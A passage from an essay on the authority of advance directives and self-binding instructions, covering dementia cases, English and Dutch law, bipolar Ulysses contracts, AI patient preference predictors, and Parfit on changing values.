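If dementia made Margo a different person, the new Margo would have no claim to the old Margo's pension, and a friend who had known her for 40 years would be visiting a stranger. Few people treat a relative with dementia that way. Even if she were a different person, the directive would not lose its authority in every case. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that if the later individual is no longer a person at all, the earlier one has something like a property right over her, much as people have a say over their own corpses. That is hard to accept when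 the later individual is conscious and still enjoys her meals.

In Jeff McMahan's version, people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological links to that past and future weaken. This explains why a directive might lose force gradually as dementia advances, without claiming that the earlier Margo has ceased to exist. But McMahan thought that the earlier person's interests should prevail over those of someone who was no longer a person, partly because he doubted that a severely demented patient had a strong interest in living.

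Dresser's practical objection is the most persuasive. People often sign directives about dementia without having seen much of it. A patient who refuses treatment today can ask what it would do and reconsider, but someone who refuses it 20 years ahead may imagine a future quite unlike Margo's. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review, describes projection bias, people's tendency to assume that their current preferences will last even as their health and emotions change.

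Some people do know what they are refusing. A woman who has nursed her mother through eight years of Alzheimer's could write that she wants no antibiotics "even if I seem happy". Doctors might still hesitate to follow her directive, but they couldn't say she had failed to imagine being content with the disease.

### What a person with dementia can still value

Jaworska disputes Dworkin's account of what dementia takes away. The capacity for autonomy, as Dworkin describes it, combines the ability to hold values with the ability to work out how to act on them. Alzheimer's can destroy the ability to work out how to act long before it destroys the ability to hold values. A patient in the middle stages may care about her family, or believe that it is good to help others, yet forget from one minute to the next what she was doing about it.

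Jaworska holds that such a patient's present values have authority and that her surrogate should help her live by them. Suppose the patient once valued independence above everything and for that reason refused life-prolonging treatment in advance. She has since lost that commitment but still values her ties to her children. Dworkin would follow the refusal because the patient can no longer run her own life, whereas Jaworska would treat her because the patient still has values that give her a reason to live.

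Seana Shiffrin sets the threshold lower still. She argues that controlling one's experiences by making choices deserves protection in itself, so even a patient with simple preferences has some claim to have them followed. A defender of Dworkin can reply that choosing a sandwich doesn't matter in the same way as choosing how to live, but that reply is much weaker against Jaworska, whose patient has convictions.

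Firlik's description shows that Margo enjoyed things, but not whether she valued any of them in Jaworska's sense. A carer could look for signs such as pride, shame or distress at letting someone down, but might interpret them wishfully. For example, a loving daughter may think a behaviour expresses a lasting value when a doctor thinks it is only a habit.

Jaworska has also argued that some patients who have lost the ability to value should still be kept alive, because a period of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas survival is vital to the patient now. This is plausible for a contented patient with years ahead of her, but less so for someone who had organised her life around a conviction that treatment would violate, such as a religious rule.

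### The English rules

English law gives more weight to a refusal of treatment made in advance than to other past wishes. Surrogates must normally decide in a patient's best interests, but sections 24 to 26 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 make an exception for a valid and applicable advance decision. Doctors must follow it as if the patient had capacity and were refusing the treatment now. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, reports that one hospital trust paid Brenda Grant's family £45,000 after feeding her for 22 months against the terms of her directive.

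The person must be at least 18 and have capacity when she makes the decision. She must specify the treatment, but can do so in everyday words. If the treatment would keep her alive, her refusal must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She can refuse treatment in this way but can't demand it.

She doesn't need medical advice. Ruck Keene argues that ignorance should matter only if it shows that she lacked the capacity to decide, just as a competent patient can refuse treatment today for poor reasons. Dresser's worry about uninformed directives therefore has limited effect in English law. But the Act makes a refusal inapplicable if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient failed to anticipate something, such as a new cure, that would have changed her decision. A relative could also argue that Margo never anticipated being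 happy, but Ruck Keene warns that such reasoning comes close to replacing a patient's autonomy with paternalism.

An advance decision stops being valid if the person withdraws it while she has capacity, or later gives an attorney power over the same treatment. It also fails if she does "anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". Parliament didn't specify whether she must still have capacity when she does it.

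### A change of faith and a change of mind

The older case of *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003) raised a simpler version of the problem. A Jehovah's Witness had signed a refusal of blood, then left that faith for Islam. When she became too ill to decide for herself, Mr Justice Munby allowed a transfusion because she had given up the belief on which the refusal depended, even though she had never revoked it in writing.

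Munby held that people can always revoke an advance directive while they have capacity, and that a clause making one irrevocable is void. In his view, people can no more sign away their lives than sell themselves into slavery. He left open the "twilight" position, in which a patient has lost capacity but can still express wishes. HE's change of faith doesn't resolve that question, because she was competent when she changed it.

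Christie argued in 2019 that only acts done with capacity should defeat a directive. The other two ways of ending a directive require capacity, and courts often interpret a general phrase in a list in light of the specific items before it. A broader reading would also let a person undo her directive while in the confused state she had planned for. But Christie acknowledged that the narrower reading could require doctors to let a contented patient die.

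Two years later, in *Re PW*, Mr Justice Poole (2021) took the broader view. Mrs W was 80 and had Alzheimer's disease, severe anaemia and an ulcerated stomach tumour that could bleed fatally at any time. With a transfusion and further treatment, she might live another five to ten years. She had been a Jehovah's Witness for most of her adult life and had signed a refusal of blood in 2001.

One afternoon, a doctor asked whether she would accept blood if it would save her life. She said she would if it was "clean", meaning free from disease. Half an hour later she refused, saying that she would die and that she had made her peace with Jehovah. The doctor first concluded that, on balance, she had capacity to refuse. After reflection he decided that she didn't, because her second set of answers seemed formulaic. If he had kept to his first opinion and the judge had agreed, her refusal would have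 settled the matter without any directive.

Poole heard the case by telephone overnight and ruled the directive invalid. Mrs W had agreed to blood in the first conversation. A year earlier she had given her four children a power of attorney without telling them about her refusal, and she had since insisted that a hospital remove a "do not resuscitate" notice from her records. Poole then authorised the transfusion, finding it to be in her best interests.

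Parts of this reasoning are questionable. A person can want resuscitation and still refuse blood. Mrs W had withheld power over life-sustaining treatment from her children, and their hostility to her religion gave her a reason not to discuss it with them. Someone who has held a belief for decades may express it sincerely in set phrases. But waiting for better evidence could have killed her, while an unwanted transfusion, though a grave wrong to a Jehovah's Witness, leaves her alive.

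Poole's test requires a clear inconsistency, so not every stray remark defeats a directive. In an earlier case, *Re QQ*, another judge said that a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment wouldn't have been enough. Margo's pleasure in her sandwiches probably wouldn't defeat her directive if it had foreseen a contented life with dementia, but a repeated request for medicine might.

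### The Dutch euthanasia rulings

The Netherlands even lets people ask in advance for a doctor to end their life. In 2016 a geriatrician did so for a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in a nursing home in The Hague. She had made a written request earlier but could no longer confirm it. Five bodies ruled on the case over the next four years, according to *Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. A criminal court acquitted the doctor of murder, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020.

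According to the summary published by the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020), a doctor may act on such a request only if the patient asked specifically for euthanasia in the event that advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. Doctors may look beyond the wording to other evidence of what she intended. She must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and there is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of the usual one.

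A patient's present behaviour can block her earlier request for euthanasia. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020), in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, give the example of a patient who can't receive euthanasia because she acts as if she wants to live, even though she no longer has the capacity to withdraw her request. A patient who seems content can't receive it either, because she isn't suffering unbearably.

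A Dutch doctor therefore couldn't give Margo euthanasia, however clearly she had asked for it. In England, a valid refusal could still require doctors to leave her pneumonia untreated. The difference partly reflects the distinction between killing a patient and not treating her. The Dutch rules also mostly avoid Dworkin's problem, because they require the earlier request and the present suffering to support the same decision.

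They don't avoid it entirely. The court held that a patient with advanced dementia doesn't have to confirm that she wants to die, and that a doctor may have reason to sedate her beforehand in case she behaves unpredictably. Someone then has to decide whether a patient who pulls her arm away is objecting to death or to the needle. Medical Xpress (2020) reported fewer than 20 such cases among people with advanced dementia between 2002 and the doctor's trial in 2019. In November 2020, after the ruling, the Dutch review committees relaxed their guidance for doctors, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020).

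### Asking to be overruled

Some people want their directive to override their own later objections. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a psychiatric "Ulysses contract", or self-binding directive, a person with a recurring illness asks, while well, to be treated during a future episode even if she refuses treatment then.

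Someone with bipolar disorder may know from experience that in a manic episode she will feel wonderful, stop her medication and spend her savings. While well, she could write that if she goes three nights with almost no sleep and starts giving money away, her sister should call the hospital, and the hospital should admit her whatever she says at the time.

Her case for binding herself is stronger than Margo's because she has been through earlier episodes and so knows much more about the state she is planning for. She can also expect to recover and say whether the doctors were right to overrule her, which Margo will never do.

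Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people in the UK who reported having the condition. Of the 565 who explained their views in writing, 82% endorsed such directives and 12% rejected them. Most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. Opponents cited practical problems and human rights concerns, and some said their thinking when unwell was also valid.

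The respondents strongly supported the idea of self-binding directives, but they chose to take part, and endorsing a directive in a survey is different from being grateful after a hospital has enforced one. The most useful evidence would come from interviewing patients after they had recovered from a crisis in which doctors followed their directives over their objections.

English law gives these documents little binding force. People can't use an advance decision to demand treatment, and a clause telling others to disregard their later contrary behaviour has no effect. In one case about a woman with anorexia, the judge said he would have found such a clause invalid. A self-binding request would still count as a past wish when someone decides what is in the patient's best interests. Dutch mental health law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008.

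Timing is the main difficulty. The person wants help early in an episode, before she has emptied her bank account, but at that stage she may still have capacity. If she does, enforcing the directive would override a competent refusal, which is much harder to justify than overriding one caused by mania. Waiting until she has clearly lost capacity is safer in principle but may defeat the directive's purpose.

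### How strictly people want doctors to follow a directive

People who write directives may not all want them followed to the letter, though the debate between Dworkin and Dresser can give the impression that they do. In *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directives followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 patients whether they would want dialysis continued or stopped if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice in the patient's best interests.

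| Leeway to override the directive | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

No single rule about how strictly surrogates must follow directives would suit this group, because 61% wanted at least some flexibility and 39% wanted none. The obvious remedy is to have people state in the directive how binding it is, so that a surrogate who departs from it with permission is still doing what the patient asked.

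Later studies also found that many people want flexibility. Puchalski and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions for them*, analysed interviews with two groups of hospital patients, the very old and the seriously ill. In both groups, more than 70% preferred to have their family and doctor make resuscitation decisions rather than follow the patient's own stated preference.

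These answers could be careless, since a survey question takes only a few seconds to answer. *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* tested this by having people deliberate in groups about whether surrogates should be able to enrol patients in medical research. Deliberation made them more willing to give surrogates leeway for a study involving a lumbar puncture, and the effect lasted at least a month. Even for a high-risk gene transfer study, 71% would let a surrogate depart from their stated wishes after deliberating.

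People in these studies were trusting relatives and doctors, who can sit with a patient and see how she is. They might not give an AI proxy the same freedom. The findings also suggest that people want more than accuracy from a surrogate, which matters for proposals to have AI predict a patient's choice where no directive exists.

### How long the wishes last

A strict directive is easier to defend if people's wishes are stable. Early reviews suggested they were, but according to *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences*, those reviews relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. Research with more interviews over longer periods has found that wishes change.

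Some wishes change more than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports how frail older people rated the importance of six things, three times over 24 weeks. Ratings for being comfortable and remaining independent were the steadiest, staying stable for 86% of participants. Ratings for extending life, which is the subject of many directives, were stable for only 61%.

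Much of this change does not show in the group's averages. At the start, 43% rated extending life as important, compared with 32% after 12 weeks and 39% after 24. The first and last figures are similar, though about four in ten people changed their rating at some point. The sample was small, with 54 people in the stability figure for extending life, and all of them had recently been acutely ill. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, a review of similar research, notes that most such studies involved white older adults living at home in North America or Europe.

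Regular reviews would catch some of these changes, but expiry dates can be dangerous. Ruck Keene describes XB, a man with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes. He wanted doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. One of the professionals present when he made his directive had filled in a "valid until" box on the form, which was downloaded from the internet, without asking him. By the time the dispute reached court, that date was days away and XB could no longer make a new directive. Before it passed, the judge found that XB had never agreed to a time limit.

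### When an earlier instruction should prevail

An earlier instruction should not prevail merely because it is in writing. If the person has capacity for the decision, her present wish should normally prevail, though problems can still arise when competent people change their minds. If her capacity comes and goes, others should wait for it to return when the decision can be delayed. Mrs W's doctor could go back half an hour later, but could not safely wait until the following week.

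The proxy also has more reason to follow the instruction if she had capacity when she gave it, understood the kind of situation she is now in, and said that it should hold even if she later objected. "No antibiotics if I have advanced dementia, even if I seem happy" meets these conditions far better than "no heroic measures". A rule someone writes after three manic episodes meets them better than one written after reading a leaflet.

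The principal's present wish deserves less weight if it comes from an illness she expects to recover from, and if she regretted similar wishes after earlier episodes. It deserves more if it lasts or expresses something she still values. The proxy also needs more certainty when a mistake would do more harm, so withholding a cure requires much more certainty than delaying a purchase for two days.

Whether doctors should follow Margo's imaginary directive depends on what she knew when she wrote it and what she seems to want now. If she had known contented people with dementia and written that her refusal should stand regardless, doctors would have a good reason to follow it, as long as she didn't now seem to want treatment. If she had signed a general form years earlier and was now asking for medicine, they should give it to her.

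An AI proxy would often have less evidence than a doctor. Suppose the traveller has bipolar disorder. While well, she tells her proxy that if she orders more than three long-haul flights in a week, it should hold the bookings for two days and alert her sister, even if she tells it not to. One night she orders five flights and tells it to ignore the rule. The proxy can't diagnose mania, and she may have a good reason to travel. But she wrote the rule from experience for this situation, and if she is well, the delay will do little more than raise her fares. The proxy is therefore justified in holding the bookings for two days while her sister finds out how she is, but not in refusing her orders for the rest of the month.

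## Predicting the choice of someone who cannot be asked

Many people lose capacity without having left a directive. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity at the time of a key treatment decision. A 2017 study they cite found that only about one in three American adults had completed any kind of advance directive. Many directives are also too vague to settle the question doctors face.

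*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months after doctors resuscitated her, she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no directive, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want the feeding to continue. The paper proposes an AI system that would predict her answer.

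### How well relatives guess

An unconscious patient can't say whether her husband has judged her wishes correctly, so researchers ask a competent person which treatments she would want if, for example, a stroke left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. A relative separately predicts her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life.

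The relatives were right about 68% of the time. Accuracy varies widely between studies. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients with cognitive impairment, it ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. That is more variation than *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) suggests when it treats 68% as a level that relatives rarely exceed. Random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no questions right, and Earp and colleagues say that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

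Conversation seems to help relatives predict what a patient would choose. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, relatives who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In a 1997 study, relatives predicted better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher. Some errors therefore probably occur because families have never discussed the subject, and they could correct those by talking, without a computer.

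### From population surveys to a personal model

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large, representative group of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record their age, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which answers and use this to predict what a patient would want. It might predict, for example, that most young women with S's background would refuse artificial feeding.

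Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the prediction. It could be something for doctors and relatives to discuss, a weak default that applies unless a relative objects, or a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values. Under a strong default, relatives who disagreed would have to produce evidence against a statistical prediction. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), Howard, Rivlin and colleagues report that surrogates thought the predictor was a good idea but wanted to decide how to use it.

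A model based only on such characteristics makes the same prediction for everyone with the same profile. If 80% of women like S would refuse feeding, the model predicts refusal for all of them and is wrong about the other 20%, including those who have written at length about wanting to live.

Earp and colleagues propose a version, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), that is meant to recognise such people. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, blog posts and medical records, and if possible on her own answers to hypothetical treatment questions. They could give the medical material more weight by training on it more times than on, for example, her shopping history. The system would also estimate how sure she was and how much she wanted her family involved. It might predict that S would want feeding even though most women like her would not.

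### The first tests

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp et al., 2025) presents the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences, built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The predictor identified their treatment preferences in the event of cardiac arrest with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. It did as well as or better than participants' relatives, according to the Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025).

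Two of the prototype's developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier argued that digital twins don't respect patients' autonomy. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out the irony and call the prototype "P4-like". But its developers trained it on a population survey, so it is closer to Rid and Wendler's design. It can detect that certain kinds of people tend to want resuscitation, but it doesn't represent any individual's reasons for wanting it. As with digital twins, its accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone.

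Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, came closer to modelling individuals. They showed GPT-4, now an old model, 28 choices by one patient between pairs of treatments that differed in survival, cost and side effects on health. It then predicted about 70% of the patient's next 20 choices. With only five examples, it predicted 53%, barely better than chance. However, the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer.

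The highest figure comes from *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the medical school at the National University of Singapore, where several of the P4's proponents work. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. The page doesn't give the number of participants or say whether they answered before they saw the system's suggestion. If they saw it first, it may have persuaded some of them to agree.

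Earp and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues' digital twins, and say that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the 85% is the twins' accuracy relative to how consistently people reproduced their own answers, so it isn't comparable with the relatives' 68%.

All these tests used hypothetical questions and people who could answer them. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, found that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the idea appeared. They attribute this to developers designing predictors to work like advance directives, which supply a few general preferences regardless of how quickly doctors must act or who else is involved.

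### A correct guess and a person's own decision

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have chosen with a moral claim that others should therefore choose it. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

Some critics hold that even a correct prediction may fail to respect the patient's autonomy. One objection is that a population survey uses the wrong reasons, since if S refused feeding, it would not be because she is 26. The personalised predictor partly meets this objection by using what S wrote. The philosopher Marco Annoni goes further, requiring that the preference come from an act of self-determination by the patient. Funer and Hempeler agree that a directive has a different status from a prediction. Quoting Buchanan and Brock, they argue that a directive is "performative", meaning that,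 like any instruction, it authorises others to act as well as giving evidence of what the person wants.

Earp and colleagues reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees. Suppose S's husband knew from a recent conversation that she would want to be fed, but couldn't explain why. Few people would say he disrespected her by relying on that. The example is a good answer to critics who demand that a predictor understand the patient's reasons, but a weaker one to Annoni, because the husband is passing on something S told him and the predictor is not. If S never told anyone what she wanted, though, her husband is guessing too, and Annoni's objection gives no reason to prefer his guess to the predictor's.

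Patients may also care how others reach the decision. Someone might accept a prediction based on her medical records but object to one based on her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people choose the predictor's data sources in advance or refuse the predictor altogether.

### Online traces and missing answers

Critics doubt that online writing shows what people want, because users post a flattering version of their lives and fear of judgement affects what they say about death and illness. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more honestly online, that developers can use interviews and questionnaires instead, and that people also try to make a good impression in conversations about future care. The last point is fair, but someone who fills in a form about ventilators at least knows she is answering a medical question, which isn't true of someone who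 jokes after a bad day that someone should pull the plug.

The next difficulty is that nobody can check a prediction afterwards. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, they can't ask her. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues accept the problem but note that it applies equally to relatives' predictions. They propose comparing relatives and predictors on hypothetical scenarios, and studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they regain it. Such studies could show which method is more accurate on average, but not whether a particular prediction about S was right.

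The proposed test conflicts with another of Earp and colleagues' claims. They say a predictor should identify treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, and shouldn't rule out an intravenous drip merely because she had a morbid fear of needles. But if someone with that fear refuses the drip in a hypothetical scenario and the predictor's answer is yes, the test counts an error, even though the predictor may be right by Earp and colleagues' own standard. As with digital twins, researchers would also have to ask people which of their own answers they regard as mistakes.

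### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personal predictor fails whatever data it has. Its prediction is supposed to be accurate and based on values the patient herself expressed, which is possible only if her messages contain something relevant to the decision. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to read the messages. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from its general training and produces a population-based guess that looks personal.

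Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier, Alice had told a close friend she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A predictor trained on her messages predicts that she would refuse life support. The prediction is right, but it omits that she said this a month ago, to a close friend, in a long and thoughtful conversation. Those details are the family's best reasons to trust it.

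Now suppose Alice never wrote anything relevant, but the predictor still gives the answer that she wants to stay on life support, with the same confidence. Her family can't tell this answer from a well-founded one, because no one can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular message. They would find it even harder to question an answer in Alice's style, such as a plea that she is scared of dying.

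In the most realistic case, the evidence is mixed. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Recently she told a friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. The old view appears in far more messages, so the model will probably repeat it, much as a proxy that counts purchases keeps buying the cheap fare.

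Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would find and quote what the patient said. It would divide Alice's messages into passages, keep the date and source of each, and represent each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists. It would turn the doctor's question into two statements, one for life support and one against, and find the passages closest in meaning to each. The family would read these passages, with links to the original messages, and decide with the doctors.

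Quoting Alice's remark to her friend is clearly better than giving a prediction alone. Quoting her messages about her religious doubts would also help, but only by showing her family what she had hidden from them. Marchegiani acknowledges that quoting messages increases the privacy risk, and suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review them first.

The retriever also interprets what it retrieves. Marchegiani's sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, but many donors would want doctors to try everything first.

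The argument's weakest assumption is that the messages either reveal the preference or contain nothing useful. Suppose Alice never wrote about illness, but over ten years she wrote about refusing help after breaking her leg, leaving a good job because her manager checked everything she did, and ending a relationship with a man who wanted to run her finances. No single message answers the doctor's question, and a search might return none of them. Someone who read them all would still have some reason to think she would hate complete dependence. That inference draws on Alice's own values, but also needs general knowledge of how people with such values tend to choose.

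Marchegiani concedes in a note that a predictor's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. She would want the predictor to beat both her retriever and human surrogates, probably by a significant margin, to make up for the lost transparency.

A system could also both predict a patient's choice and retrieve passages that support the prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. A fine-tuned model might invent such an email, but a link to the original would let John's family check. A useful experiment would give some relatives the retrieved passages, others a prediction and others nothing, then compare how closely each group's answers matched the patient's own.

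### Correcting the draft while competent

A prediction could also become a directive if the person reviews it while she still has capacity. Earp and colleagues credit Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style with suggesting that a predictor could draft a directive for her to approve or edit. Funer and Hempeler also support this use. The model might predict that the traveller would want antibiotics but not a ventilator if she could no longer recognise her family, and she might cross out the part about the ventilator in the draft. Once she signs it, doctors have her decision and no longer need the model's estimate.

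The danger is that she signs without really deciding. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools may steer people towards certain wordings, oversimplify hard choices or invent medical facts. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that helping to develop an agent may make people trust it too much. Participants in that study helped to develop agents to represent them, including in a simulated market for solar power. Someone who approves 30 prefilled answers in four minutes has made few of those decisions herself. The tool could ask for her own answers to the most serious questions before showing its predictions, and then discuss any differences with her.

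Funer and Hempeler want developers to put at least as much effort into advance care planning as into prediction. In advance care planning, people discuss their goals and values and record their wishes. Digital tools can already simulate future illnesses, explain treatments in simpler language and store directives where hospitals can find them. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promoting such planning have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that it influenced end-of-life decisions or made care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed, but see that as a reason to improve the tools.

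Neither side can yet show that its technology improves care. Planning has the advantage that even an unfinished directive may start a family conversation, which seems to make relatives better at predicting what the patient would choose. Planning would probably not have helped S, because few healthy 26-year-olds plan for a severe brain injury.

### Predictions as evidence of what is good for someone

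In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a use for preference prediction that avoids the dispute about autonomy. Doctors often have to judge a patient's best interests, particularly in intensive care. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictions could make these judgements more accurate, consistent and quick, even if impersonal data can never show what the patient would have decided. Doctors could use predictions this way without pretending that the patient had made the decision.

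This is a sensible way to use a population survey for a patient who has no relatives and left no record of her wishes. But healthy respondents may misjudge life with a disability, much as Dresser warned that people who sign directives might. The views of people who already live with the condition would often be better evidence of her best interests.

### How much weight a prediction deserves

A prediction, however confident, should not override a clear directive that covers the situation. The directive is the patient's decision, and a prediction that conflicts with it probably leaves out something she knew. A search of her messages could still matter if it showed that she had withdrawn the directive or given up the belief behind it, as the former Jehovah's Witness had, because that would be evidence of something she did rather than a prediction.

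A patient's other words can help doctors interpret a vague directive. If she refused "heroic measures" and had once used that phrase for her uncle's months on a ventilator, her doctors have good reason to think she meant ventilators. A prediction that isn't supported by such a statement deserves less weight, but it may help doctors choose between two plausible readings.

A relative's testimony may be a report or a guess. If S's husband says she told him last spring, after a serious conversation, that she would want feeding, his report should normally outweigh a prediction. Doctors can ask him when she said it, what prompted it and whether anyone else heard. If he says only that she was a fighter, he is also predicting what she would choose.

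When a relative and a predictor are both guessing what a patient would choose, the accuracy figures suggest that the predictor would do little to settle the question. Suppose that the relative is right 68% of the time and the predictor 70%, that their errors are independent, and that each is as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients.

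| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | 476 | 224 |
| Predictor wrong | 204 | 96 |

They agree about 572 patients and are right about 83% of those, so agreement is useful. They disagree about the other 428, and the predictor is right about only 52% of those. In practice, they probably make some of the same errors, which would make agreement less reliable than this. These accuracies don't justify a strong default that requires S's parents to disprove the prediction. If her parents disagree with it, doctors have reason to ask what they know and to look at the messages it is based on. If doubt remains, doctors should turn to her best interests and, where possible, avoid irreversible steps.

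People can also set the ranking themselves. Earp and colleagues propose asking people in advance how much weight to give a predictor compared with their relatives. They cite research in which only 22% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Yet in the earlier hospital interviews, most patients preferred their family and doctor to decide. The traveller could therefore write that her sister should see what the proxy finds in her email but have the final say.

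## Values that change, and proxies that change them

Values also change in people who never lose the capacity to decide. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He tells her to regard the man who asks for that consent as a corrupted later self and makes her promise to refuse him, but in middle age he asks her to consent.

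A proxy could be in the wife's position. Suppose that at 25 the traveller cares deeply about the climate. She tells her proxy to book trains for any journey under ten hours, and to ignore her if she ever asks for a flight instead. At 45, in good health and knowing the facts, she asks for a flight.

### Whether the later self can cancel the rule

According to Parfit, most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a commitment they made to him, whatever its wording. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But if a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, the friend should still refuse when he begs, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. A self-binding directive for mania relies on the same exception. Nothing clouds the traveller's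 judgement at 45, so by this reasoning the proxy should book the flight.

The wife can accept all this and still refuse her husband if she thinks she made her promise to somebody else. Parfit thinks the psychological links between earlier and later selves, which dementia can destroy, also weaken over an ordinary life. She may feel that the idealist she married no longer exists, and that the cynic who replaced him can't release her from the promise.

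Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this argument also defeats the young man's plan. If the older man is a separate self, the younger one had no right to give away his land. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. The husband is no longer a socialist, but he has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to the whole man, so he should keep some right to release her from it.

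Beck's first point is the strongest against the traveller's old rule. If she is a different person at 45, the rule is a stranger's attempt to run her life, and if she is the same person, she can repeal it. Nobody else has a claim to her train journeys, whereas the peasants would have had a claim to the land if the Russian had already given it to them.

### Past wishes and future ones

The traveller might still have a reason of her own to respect what she used to want. Parfit imagines that for fifty years he wanted Venice to be saved and wanted to help save it, and paid into a fund for it, until a new passion took over and he stopped caring. A wish to go swimming when the moon rises usually lapses if the swimmer loses interest, but he had wanted Venice saved whether or not he went on caring. If a good life is one in which a person's desires are fulfilled, a desire he held for fifty years seems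 to count even after he has lost it.

Parfit thinks people can reasonably ignore a past desire if they now reject the ideal behind it. Other desires fade without such a change of view. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit wanted most to be a poet. He never decided that poetry was less worthwhile, yet he thinks most people would find it hard to believe that he has a strong reason to write poems now.

Some people see a change in their own values as a corruption. If the traveller says "I've become lazy about flying, so hold me to the old rule", the proxy should hold her to the old rule, because that is her current instruction.

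The philosopher L. A. Paul calls events that change a person's core values, such as becoming a parent, "transformative experiences." Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who enjoys close friendships and volunteer work and would rather not adopt a child, but who knows that as a parent they would prefer parenthood. Telling this person to choose what they prefer doesn't help, because their preferences depend on what they choose. Asking which preferences they would prefer to have may not help either, since parenthood could change that answer too.

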